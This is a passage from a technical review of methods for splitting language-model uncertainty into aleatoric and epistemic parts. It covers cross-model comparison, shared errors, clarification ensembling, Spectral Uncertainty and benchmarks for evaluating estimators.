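The printed formula for the third step is flawed because it averages over all n² pairs of the tested model's answers, including each answer paired with itself. These self-pairs always have a similarity of 1, so including them multiplies the aleatoric term by (n − 1)/n on average. This reduces the term by a tenth with ten answers and by half with two.

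Suppose the two sampled answers are A and B. The only informative comparison is between A and B, which mismatch completely, so the aleatoric term should be 1. The formula gives 0.5 because it also compares each answer with itself. For the model that answers A 60% of the time, these self-pairs lower the expected aleatoric term with two samples from 0.48 to 0.24. The total stays at 0.40 as long as the comparison set excludes the tested model, so the epistemic term rises from −0.08 to 0.16. Leaving out the self-pairs and dividing by n(n − 1) removes the error.

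The main experiments used two answers per model to compute the epistemic term. If the code followed the printed formula, the reported epistemic results wrongly include half of the spread in the tested model's own answers. This error is zero when the tested model always gives the same answer.

### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Granite, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven of the ten tasks were sets of questions, and the other three were school mathematics, German-to-English translation and summarisation. To use the same number of answers for each estimate, they calculated total uncertainty from two answers by each of the five models and aleatoric uncertainty from ten answers by the tested model. A larger Llama model graded the answers against reference answers.

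They measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one. This statistic is called AUROC, and chance gives 0.5. These are averages over the five models for seven of the tasks:

| Task | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
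| WMT16 (translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summarisation) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The paper's summary table gives much lower values for translation, which conflict with its results for the individual models. The translation row above is the average of those individual results.

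Total uncertainty beat the aleatoric term on all ten tasks, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.15), CoQA (0.14) and translation (0.13). The HotpotQA result is more reliable than the other two because it is based on more errors. With only 100 prompts per task, each model gave 29 to 42 wrong answers on HotpotQA, but only three to nine on CoQA and on translation.

Drawing more samples from the tested model did not produce the same improvement. In a separate test on TriviaQA, the aleatoric term had an average AUROC of 0.77 with 20 samples, while total uncertainty reached 0.89 with one sample from each of five models.

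The epistemic term alone did worse than the aleatoric term on seven of the ten tasks, although on translation this was due to a single model. The experiments therefore support using total uncertainty to flag likely errors. They give much less support to the claim that subtracting the aleatoric term from the total isolates epistemic uncertainty, and a user who only wants to find errors does not need to do that subtraction.

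The epistemic term was most useful when the tested model gave consistent answers. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric terms, wrong answers had significantly higher epistemic terms than right ones. An earlier method used a second model only when the first model's answers varied moderately, so it would have missed these confident errors.

#### Declining to answer

A system can use the scores to decide which questions to leave unanswered. On HotpotQA, the five models were right 63% of the time on average. Dropping the most uncertain fifth of the questions raised accuracy to 66% when they were ranked by the aleatoric term and to 69% when they were ranked by the total. Averaged over all cut-offs, the total gave a lower error rate than the aleatoric term on every task, but it sometimes did worse at particular cut-offs. On TruthfulQA, dropping a fifth of the questions left an accuracy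 of 75% with the aleatoric term and 73% with the total.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The total raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The result for Claude is only slightly better than chance.

#### Tasks with many valid answers

As with ensembles, disagreement between models need not mean ignorance when a task has several valid answers, as summarization does. On XSum, the epistemic term alone scored 0.37 for Llama and 0.31 for Qwen, so it usually rated their good summaries as more uncertain than their bad ones. The total also did slightly worse than the aleatoric term for these two models, although it did better on average.

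Across the tasks, the epistemic term worked better when the models got the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72) and worse when each model correctly answered questions that the others got wrong (−0.72). A correct answer then looks uncertain because the other models' answers are wrong. The method therefore suits questions with one answer that most of the models get right.

The results also depend on how similarity between answers is measured. Embeddings can place two different names or dates close together because the sentences around them are alike. Replacing embeddings with a model that checks whether one answer implies the other raised the average AUROC of total uncertainty on TriviaQA from 0.82 to 0.86, but hardly changed that of the aleatoric term.

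### Models that share mistakes

The main objection to the method is that language models learn from similar data and so make similar mistakes. If every model always answers "glucagon", all three quantities are zero. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the rate at which all models agree on one wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect such errors.

Comparing models' answers is less useful when two models give the same wrong answer than when they give different wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, against 13% at random.

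Random guessing is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) adjusts for each model's preferences among the wrong options. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model were both wrong 15 times and gave the same wrong answer 10 of those times (67%), compared with 31% expected by chance. The models usually gave these shared wrong answers consistently, so both the aleatoric term and the total would have been low. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

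Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate the problem, since they offer only a few ways to be wrong. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied names that models made up while writing Rust code. Of the invented module names, 55% came from more than one model, compared with 25% of the other invented names. The paper attributes the overlap in module names to gaps in the training data that lead different models to the same confusion, and the other inventions more to context.

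#### How much another model adds

A second model still adds more information than a second sample from the same model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the errors in small models' rough numerical estimates. The errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two samples from the same model and 0.59 between two different models. At those correlations, 30 samples from one model carry as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, and one estimate from each of 30 models carries as much as 1.65.

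Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same calculation to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If k models have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent votes. With φ = 0.391, nine models are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, the study counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items that divided them, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

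Ambiguity also affects other measurements of this kind. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of that correlation would remain even if all three models forecast perfectly. If each gave an event its true probability of 0.9 and the event did not happen, they would all miss by the same amount because of aleatoric uncertainty, not shared ignorance.

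#### Different developers and different errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how many errors a second model can expose. They have two models judge true and false claims. Let e₁ and e₂ be the rates at which the models accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

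shared error = e₁e₂ + ρ √[e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)]

and the share of the better model's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing is

1 − shared error / min(e₁, e₂)

Suppose one model accepts 5% of false claims and a second accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the false claims, and the second rejects 90% of those the first accepts. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 between the text answers of open models. If the two models' errors have that correlation, both accept 2.1% of the false claims, and the second rejects only 57% of those the first accepts.

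In tests, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the shared error only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgments, the shared error rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared error depends on the accuracy of both models as well as on the correlation, so lower accuracy in the second model can cancel the benefit of its greater independence. These figures come from classifiers that read the models' internal activations, so they are only indirect evidence about written answers.

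Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to predict shared errors from written answers alone. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than apart, after removing the effects of length and of which characters appeared. Pairs whose responses shared less structure by this measure gave the same wrong answer less often on ten separate tests, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). Differences in meaning between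 the responses did not predict more independent errors once the researchers held this measure constant.

They then used the measure to select groups of five models. When these groups answered by majority vote, they got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other groups of similar ability. A black-box user could choose comparison models the same way without labelled questions, but the improvement would probably be small.

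### Testing a model stronger than the comparison models

Comparison models need to be about as accurate as the model being tested, and this condition is hard to meet for a leading model. Suppose a strong model answers 95 of 100 single-answer questions correctly, and a weaker one answers 70 correctly, all of which the strong model also gets right. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on Helm.

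| Strong model | Weaker model | Questions | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 70 | No |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 2 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 3 | No |

The models disagree on 27 questions, and the strong model is right on 25 of them. The comparison misses three of the strong model's five errors. In this example, the disagreement mostly reflects gaps in the weaker model's knowledge.

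Kim and colleagues observed the same effect when one model graded other models against its own answers. Each grader underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong wherever its own answers were wrong. It also overrated less accurate models that shared its mistakes.

Hamidieh and colleagues got more encouraging results when they tested larger Gemma and Qwen models on TriviaQA against comparison models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Total uncertainty still ranked errors better than the aleatoric term did, even for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, although both scores became less accurate as the tested model grew. Comparison with weaker models can evidently still reveal some of a stronger model's errors. But a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024 is much closer in ability to these comparison models than the leading models of late 2026 would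 be.

Using equally strong comparison models reduces the false warnings but may increase the number of shared errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues found the same trend on their leaderboards.

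Some later evidence suggests the opposite. In *HalluScore* (2026), GPT-5 made things up on fewer questions than other models did, and its overlap with most of them was often below 35%, compared with 69.8% between two Qwen models. But overlap here means that both models made something up on the same question, even if their answers differed. A model that makes few errors will also tend to have a small overlap with others.

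The most recent large comparison, Chen's (2026) *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All of them failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so a user who checks models two at a time will underestimate how often a whole group fails. On 12.7% of science questions without answer options, every model tested was wrong. These figures count joint failures whether or not the models gave the same answer, so disagreement could still reveal some of them, but it could not show which answer was right because no model gave it.

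### Finding some shared errors without labels

A user with reference answers can count how many of a model's errors each comparison model exposes. For a user without them, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking the model and a comparison model about pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself. If both models do this, the user knows that they share an error, even without checking which claim is true.

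In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and its answers are as consistent as those of a model that accepts only the true one. The check is therefore least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves. For example, two models would pass it if both accepted "type 1 diabetes is a lack of glucagon" and both rejected "type 1 diabetes is a lack of insulin".

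## Clarifying the question to isolate ambiguity

Instead of comparing several models on the same question, a black-box user can clarify the question and ask the same model again. *What Is a Clarification?* gives the example "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. If a model's answers stop varying once the question specifies which film, the variation came from the question's ambiguity. If they keep varying, the cause is probably the model's lack of knowledge.

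Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, built a method on this idea:

1. Have a language model write several clarified versions of the question, each with a single reading.
2. Ask the tested model each version several times, and group its answers by meaning.
3. Average the answer distributions over the readings. The entropy of this average is the total uncertainty.
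4. Calculate the entropy within each reading. The average of these entropies is the epistemic part.
5. Subtract the epistemic part from the total. The remainder, which measures disagreement between the readings, is the aleatoric part.

### Why the roles are reversed

This is the formula of the mutual information decomposition, but with the two labels swapped. Suppose a model answers "Holloway" with probability 0.9 and "Johansson" with 0.1 when the question names the 1967 film, and the other way round for the 2016 film. The average is 0.5/0.5, with an entropy of 0.693. The entropy within each reading is 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for the disagreement. Two different models could produce the same two distributions in reply to a single question, and the labels would then change places:

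| What varies | Disagreement (0.368) | Average entropy (0.325) |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with one question | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| The reading, with one model | Aleatoric | Epistemic |

When we decompose uncertainty over models, the uncertainty that remains after choosing one model should come from the question. Choosing one interpretation of the question instead removes its ambiguity, so the remaining uncertainty should come from the model.

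Clarification can also reveal ambiguity that repeated sampling misses. If a model always answers "Holloway" to the original question, its answers have zero entropy, but it may still answer "Johansson" when the question specifies the 2016 film.

Neither part equals the corresponding quantity under excess risk. If users mean each film equally often, the true distribution for the original question is 0.5/0.5. The averaged prediction matches it, so its excess risk is zero and the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.693. The method gives an epistemic term of 0.325 and an aleatoric term of 0.368, because the model still makes mistakes after the question names the film, and these make its answers under the two readings more alike. A model that knew neither cast and split its answers evenly under both readings would get an aleatoric score of zero for a plainly ambiguous question. A model that confidently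 swapped the two actors would get an epistemic score of zero although both answers were wrong. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term departs from the traditional definition, and they focus on the aleatoric one.

AmbigQA is a set of real search queries that annotators marked as ambiguous or clear. On 200 of these questions, the clarification method's aleatoric term, computed with GPT-3.5, detected the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. The usual split over models, using different sets of examples in the prompt in place of different models, gave an average aleatoric term of 0.13 for both ambiguous and clear questions.

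### Spectral Uncertainty

Semantic classes treat two answers as either the same or different, so "extremely high" and "somewhat high" count as no closer in meaning than two unrelated answers. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, keep the clarification step but replace the classes with degrees of similarity. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty, converts each answer into an embedding and scores every pair of answers with a kernel, a function that gives 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. The scores form a square matrix. Dividing the matrix by the number of answers gives eigenvalues λ that add up to 1, and their entropy is the von Neumann entropy:

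−Σ λ ln λ

If every pair of answers has a similarity of either 1 or 0, the eigenvalues are the fractions of answers in each semantic class, and the entropy is ordinary semantic entropy. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Their entropy is 0.693 if the answers are unrelated, 0.325 if s = 0.8 and zero if the answers are identical.

With n clarifications and m answers to each, the estimators are:

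- total: the von Neumann entropy of all nm answers together
- epistemic: the von Neumann entropy of the m answers to one clarification, averaged over the clarifications
- aleatoric: the total minus the epistemic part

The aleatoric part cannot be negative, because the entropy of a mixture of distributions is never lower than the average of their entropies. The question "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" can refer to a team or a player. If a model always answers "The New York Yankees" to the team version and "Yogi Berra" to the player version, the epistemic part is zero and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

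The size of that spread depends on γ, a setting of the kernel, which usually defines the similarity of two embeddings at distance d as exp(−γd²). Walha and colleagues set γ to 1 for most datasets but to 100 for AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous instructions from Hou and colleagues. Many of those instructions ask the model to sort a list, and the same items in a different order have nearly the same embedding. For two answers at a distance of 0.4, the entropy is 0.26 with γ = 1 and 0.69 with γ = 100. Scores computed with different values of γ are therefore not comparable, and a user with a new kind of question would have to choose γ again.

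GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications per question, and the tested model answered each one ten times. The first four rows of the table give the AUROC for detecting ambiguity with each method's aleatoric part (or semantic entropy), and the last four give the AUROC for detecting wrong answers with total uncertainty.

| Dataset and tested model | Semantic entropy | Input clarification ensembling | Spectral Uncertainty |
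|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Phi-4 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AmbigInst, Phi-4 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA, Phi-4 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Natural Questions, Phi-4 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

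Spectral Uncertainty beats the older clarification method by a large margin only on AmbigInst. On AmbigQA with the largest Qwen-3 model, the older method scored slightly higher (0.653 against 0.648). Both methods detect ambiguity better than semantic entropy, and not because they draw more answers. Spectral Uncertainty used 57 answers per question on average, but giving semantic entropy the same number raised its AUROC on AmbigQA with Phi-4 only from 0.53 to 0.55.

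The tests on wrong answers provide less evidence about the decomposition. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Walha and colleagues replaced the clarifications with five paraphrases that kept the original meaning. Hou and colleagues also used rephrasings in their tests of error detection. Neither group tested the epistemic part separately. The results support using the aleatoric part to find ambiguous questions, but do not show whether the remaining spread measures ignorance.

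### When the readings are wrong

The spread within a reading is epistemic only if the clarified question has one right answer. *What Is a Clarification?* makes this the first of three conditions:

- Uniqueness: a clarified question has exactly one answer.
- Faithfulness: that answer is also a valid answer to the original question.
- Answer equivalence: clarifications with the same answer count as one.

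If these conditions hold and every valid answer has at least one clarification, each valid answer corresponds to exactly one group of equivalent clarifications, so disagreement between readings reflects real alternatives.

Even clarifications written by human annotators can break these conditions. In AmbigQA, annotators clarified a question about the girl in ZZ Top's "Legs" video by specifying the "Eliminator girls", of whom there are three. If a model answered the clarified question by naming each of them a third of the time, its answers would have an entropy of 1.10 nats. The method would count all of that entropy as epistemic uncertainty, although every answer was right. The same happens with questions that have several valid answers no matter how they are phrased.

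Invented readings have the opposite effect. For "What is the latest version of iPhone software?", the annotators wrote readings that ask about 2014, 2016 and 2017, which change the question instead of clarifying it. A model that answers all three correctly gives three different answers, and the method counts the disagreement as aleatoric. Weaker models seem especially prone to inventing readings. Hou and colleagues' method was tested on 100 questions with a single answer. In 37% of cases, it recovered exactly the correct answers that Qwen3-4B knew, compared with 53% for simply drawing 50 answers. With GPT-5.5, both approaches reached 86%.

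If the clarifying model misses a reading of the question, it can distort either part of the uncertainty. If it returns the *Jungle Book* question unchanged and the tested model splits its answers evenly between the two actors, the method treats the whole 0.693 as epistemic. If it mentions only the 1967 film and the tested model knows that film's cast, both parts are zero. Better clarifications could improve the method considerably. When Hou and colleagues used the clarifications supplied with the datasets instead of generated ones, the AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.898 on AmbigQA and from 0.813 to 0.967 on AmbigInst.

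How a method handles "I don't know" also affects the split. If the tested model declines to answer a clarified question every time, Hou and colleagues assume that the clarification is invalid and drop it. This rule would also drop a valid reading that the model knows nothing about, which removes the clearest cases of ignorance from the epistemic part. Walha and colleagues instead tell the model to guess without revealing that it is guessing, so its ignorance stays visible as long as the guesses vary.

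#### Checking the readings against the answers

*What Is a Clarification?* introduces CircleClar, a black-box procedure that filters out many false alternatives. It asks the model to list all plausible answers and to write, for each one, a clarified question to which that answer would be correct. The model then answers each clarified question ten times. CircleClar keeps an answer only if it makes up at least 60% of the replies to its question. A system can then decline to answer if no answers survive, answer if one does, and ask the user what they mean if more than one does.

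The researchers tested CircleClar on 100 questions with corrected clarifications and scored how closely each method recovered the valid answers the model knew. With GPT-5.4-mini, CircleClar had an average F1 score of 0.74, against 0.64 for Hou and colleagues' method. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar scored 0.69 and the older method 0.78, although the researchers had tuned a threshold for the older method to maximise its score. CircleClar cannot recover a reading that the model never proposes, and its check does not catch mistakes that the model makes consistently.

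### Ambiguity that a follow-up question would remove

Hou and colleagues call ambiguity aleatoric because no amount of learning would enable a model to determine which film the user means. They also suggest letting the user choose between the clarified versions of the question, which would remove the uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, see this as a contradiction because aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible.

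Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question can be called either aleatoric or epistemic. If the conversation so far does not determine the answer, the uncertainty is aleatoric given that text. But the chatbot could ask a follow-up question, and the reply would reduce the uncertainty, which makes it epistemic. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's argument, made about engineering models, that such uncertainty is epistemic until one decides to stop gathering information and aleatoric from then on. On this view, people use the labels only to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

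Defining p* for the question as asked determines how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric at each turn. The aleatoric uncertainty about the snake's voice is 0.693 before the user names the film and zero afterwards. Whether a system should ask for clarification depends on what the user can supply, which this definition does not cover. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that users may not have the missing information either. A patient asking about drugs for type 2 diabetes may not know how well her kidneys work, so asking her about them would not narrow the options.

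#### Defining epistemic uncertainty by the available experiments

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever an available experiment could reduce. An experiment here means any observation or change of input, such as a clarification from the user, a retrieved document, a different prompt template or a different set of examples. For a question X, an answer Y and a piece of added context C,

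uncertainty reducible by C = H(Y given X) − average of H(Y given X and C)

This is the expected information gain that Wang and colleagues use to choose questions, and the disagreement between readings that Hou and colleagues call aleatoric. Uncertainty is "effectively" aleatoric if no available experiment can reduce it. Ambiguity is therefore epistemic for a chatbot that can question its user, but aleatoric for a program that processes a list of old queries.

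The proposal would end some confusion about which uncertainty counts as epistemic. Hou and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt and treated the disagreement between the resulting predictions as epistemic. According to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, Ling and co-authors treat the same kind of disagreement as aleatoric in their method. Under the proposal, it is epistemic in both cases because the user can choose better examples.

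However, one has to name the possible sources of uncertainty before measuring them, and their contributions add up only if the sources are independent. The formula also relies on the model's own predictions, so a false document that made a model certain of "glucagon" would reduce the entropy as much as a true one that made it certain of "insulin". The wider definition combines missing knowledge of the facts with missing knowledge of what the user meant. Someone who knows the casts of both *Jungle Book* films still has 0.693 nats of epistemic uncertainty under this definition because they don't know which film the user means, and reading more about the films would not reduce it.

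### Splitting uncertainty into three or four parts

Other researchers respond to the dispute by adding categories. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, distinguish input ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness, which is the variation that comes from drawing answers at random. They vary one source at a time, hold the other two fixed and calculate the semantic entropy of the answers:

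- For input ambiguity, the model answers five paraphrases of the question, always choosing the most probable next token.
- For knowledge gaps, five copies of the model, fine-tuned from different random seeds, answer the original question.
- For decoding randomness, one model answers the original question five times with random sampling.

Each part of the uncertainty is meant to suggest a remedy: a clarifying question, a search for the missing fact or a change to the sampling settings. One example asks who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*. Gemma 3 27B correctly answered "John Astin" when it always chose the most probable token, but sometimes answered "Ted Cassidy" when it sampled. Changing the sampling settings removes that error without a search.

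They measured how well each score detected wrong answers on factual questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The values are AUROC:

| Dataset and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

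The knowledge score was no better than chance even on TriviaQA's factual questions, probably because the five fine-tuned copies shared the original model's errors. A black-box user could not create such copies.

The name "input ambiguity" is also misleading. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so every paraphrase of the *Jungle Book* question is as ambiguous as the original. The score measures sensitivity to wording, which can be high even for a clear question. In one of the paper's illustrations, paraphrases of a question about which Lloyd Webber musical opened in the US on 10 December 1993 gave a score of 0.72. The date identifies one musical, so the variation shows a weakness in the model.

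The other two scores are useful on TriviaQA, where the model failed on 17% of questions when both were low and 83% when both were high. Taparia and colleagues present their scores as a diagnostic tool and state that the three parts overlap and do not add up to a total.

Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025), in *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, use four parts. A model paraphrases a question, clarifies it, answers it and then checks its answer, and each part comes from a different stage:

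| Part | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Surface form | Difference in wording between the question and its paraphrases |
| Aleatoric | Difference in meaning between the paraphrases and the clarified versions |
| Epistemic | Entropy of the answers after self-checking |
| Operational | Difference between the answers before and after self-checking |

The epistemic score detected difficult questions with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.96 on three datasets, while the aleatoric score stayed close to chance, at 0.45 to 0.53. Guo and colleagues labelled a question as uncertain if fewer than 70% of 32 answers were correct. When a question has one right answer, accuracy above 70% means that most answers agree, which keeps their entropy low. The epistemic score did well because it and the label partly measure the same thing. The test questions were mostly short and clear, so the aleatoric score's weak result does not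 show that it fails to detect ambiguity.

### The case for keeping two parts

The finer categories mostly subdivide epistemic uncertainty. If a question has one right answer, p* has no spread, so all variation between paraphrases, fine-tuned copies and samples is epistemic. Separating these sources can help a developer choose a remedy, but it does not reveal a third kind of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues also still see value in the two terms, especially for choosing training examples, provided that researchers define them and say what they will use them for.

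Splitting uncertainty into two parts is also enough to choose between asking the user and doubting the model. In *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) study systems that turn clinical questions into database queries. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi score each question for ambiguity, which calls for a more precise question, and for instability, which calls for human review. Questions that scored high on both made up 25% of the total but accounted for 51% of the errors.

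Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a similar split in agents that shop online or do household tasks in a simulation. At each step, the agent reports its confidence in its next action and, separately, its uncertainty about whether the user's request is complete. The agent asks the user for clarification if the second number reaches a threshold. Half of the tasks deliberately lacked necessary details. Averaged over five models, including GPT-5.1, the F1 score for asking at the right times on the household tasks was 73% higher than for agents that reported a single confidence score. It was 36% higher than for agents that also kept a record of their earlier scores.

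The method needs only one model call per step, whereas Spectral Uncertainty needs dozens of answers per question. But both numbers are the model's own estimates. The experiment shows that a separate score for the request improves behaviour, but it doesn't show that either score matches the aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty under p*. Some of the improvement may come from a prompt that tells the agent to look for missing details.

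## Testing whether an estimator separates the two kinds

Researchers usually test an uncertainty estimator by checking whether wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. This shows whether the estimator finds errors, but not whether it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Most test questions have one right answer, so their aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and total uncertainty (measured as expected loss) equals epistemic uncertainty. Perfect estimates of the two would then rank the answers identically. A test of separation needs questions that differ in both kinds of uncertainty.

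### AUROC and concordance

The usual statistic is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how often a wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Ties count as half. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

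AUROC needs a yes-or-no label for each answer, but excess risk can take any value from zero upwards. Tomov and colleagues therefore use concordance, which is the probability that the question with the higher estimate also has the higher true epistemic uncertainty. If three questions have estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 and true values of 0.3, 1.2 and 0.1, the estimates put two of the three pairs in the right order, so the concordance is 0.67. Random estimates would score 0.5 on average, as with AUROC.

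Both statistics depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes neither. A high value therefore does not show that the estimates have the right magnitude. Concordance also requires the true distribution p* for every question, which ordinary test sets do not include.

### Questions with known answer distributions

MAQA is a collection of questions that have several valid answers however precisely one words them, whereas those in AmbigQA are often ambiguous because of their wording. Neither collection gives probabilities for the answers, so Tomov and colleagues estimated them from English Wikipedia and called the results MAQA* and AmbigQA*. They built the two sets in five steps:

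1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer. A question about the components of the fire triangle, for example, became a question about one component.
2. The same model picked out a keyword from the question.
3. A search of 65 million short Wikipedia passages found those that contained both the keyword and a valid answer.
4. Gemma 3 12B checked whether each passage stated the fact in question. A passage that calls Steve Jobs the chief executive of Apple contains both names, but it does not say that he founded the company.
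5. Each answer's share of the remaining passages became its probability in p*. The researchers dropped any question with a valid answer that no passage supported.

MAQA* has 468 questions and AmbigQA* has 2,553. The average entropy of p* is 1.11 nats in MAQA*, about the same as for three equally probable answers. In AmbigQA* it is 0.64 nats, a little less than for two equally probable answers.

The tests covered three groups of estimators. The first measures the spread of a model's answers. It includes semantic entropy and iterative prompting, a method designed for ambiguous questions that checks how much a model's answer changes when the prompt includes another answer. The second consists of probes, small models that predict epistemic uncertainty from a language model's internal activations. The third is an ensemble of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with mutual information as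 the estimate. Tomov and colleagues tested each model as a base model and after instruction tuning, and used 2,000 TriviaQA questions for comparison. The table gives the range of concordance scores.

| Estimators | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers | 0.69–0.91 | 0.49–0.62 | 0.56–0.67 |
| Internal probes | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

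The ensemble had the most consistent scores on TriviaQA, but on MAQA* it did no better than chance. Iterative prompting scored 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA*, little better than methods that ignore ambiguity.

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random, which is accurate for the ensemble on MAQA* but understates the best scores on AmbigQA*. They also tested whether the spread of Gemma 3 12B's answers could identify questions with an epistemic uncertainty of at least ln 2. The average AUROC fell from 0.90 on TriviaQA to 0.58 on MAQA*, but the methods still scored between 0.71 and 0.75 on AmbigQA*. Tomov and colleagues attribute these higher scores to the many AmbigQA* questions whose true distribution has almost no spread.

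The probes had an advantage over the other methods because they trained on the true epistemic uncertainty of two-thirds of the questions. On MAQA* that left only 312 training examples, which may be too few. But on AmbigQA* the probes did worse than on TriviaQA despite having more training examples (about 1,700 compared with 1,333), so a shortage of training data does not explain that result.

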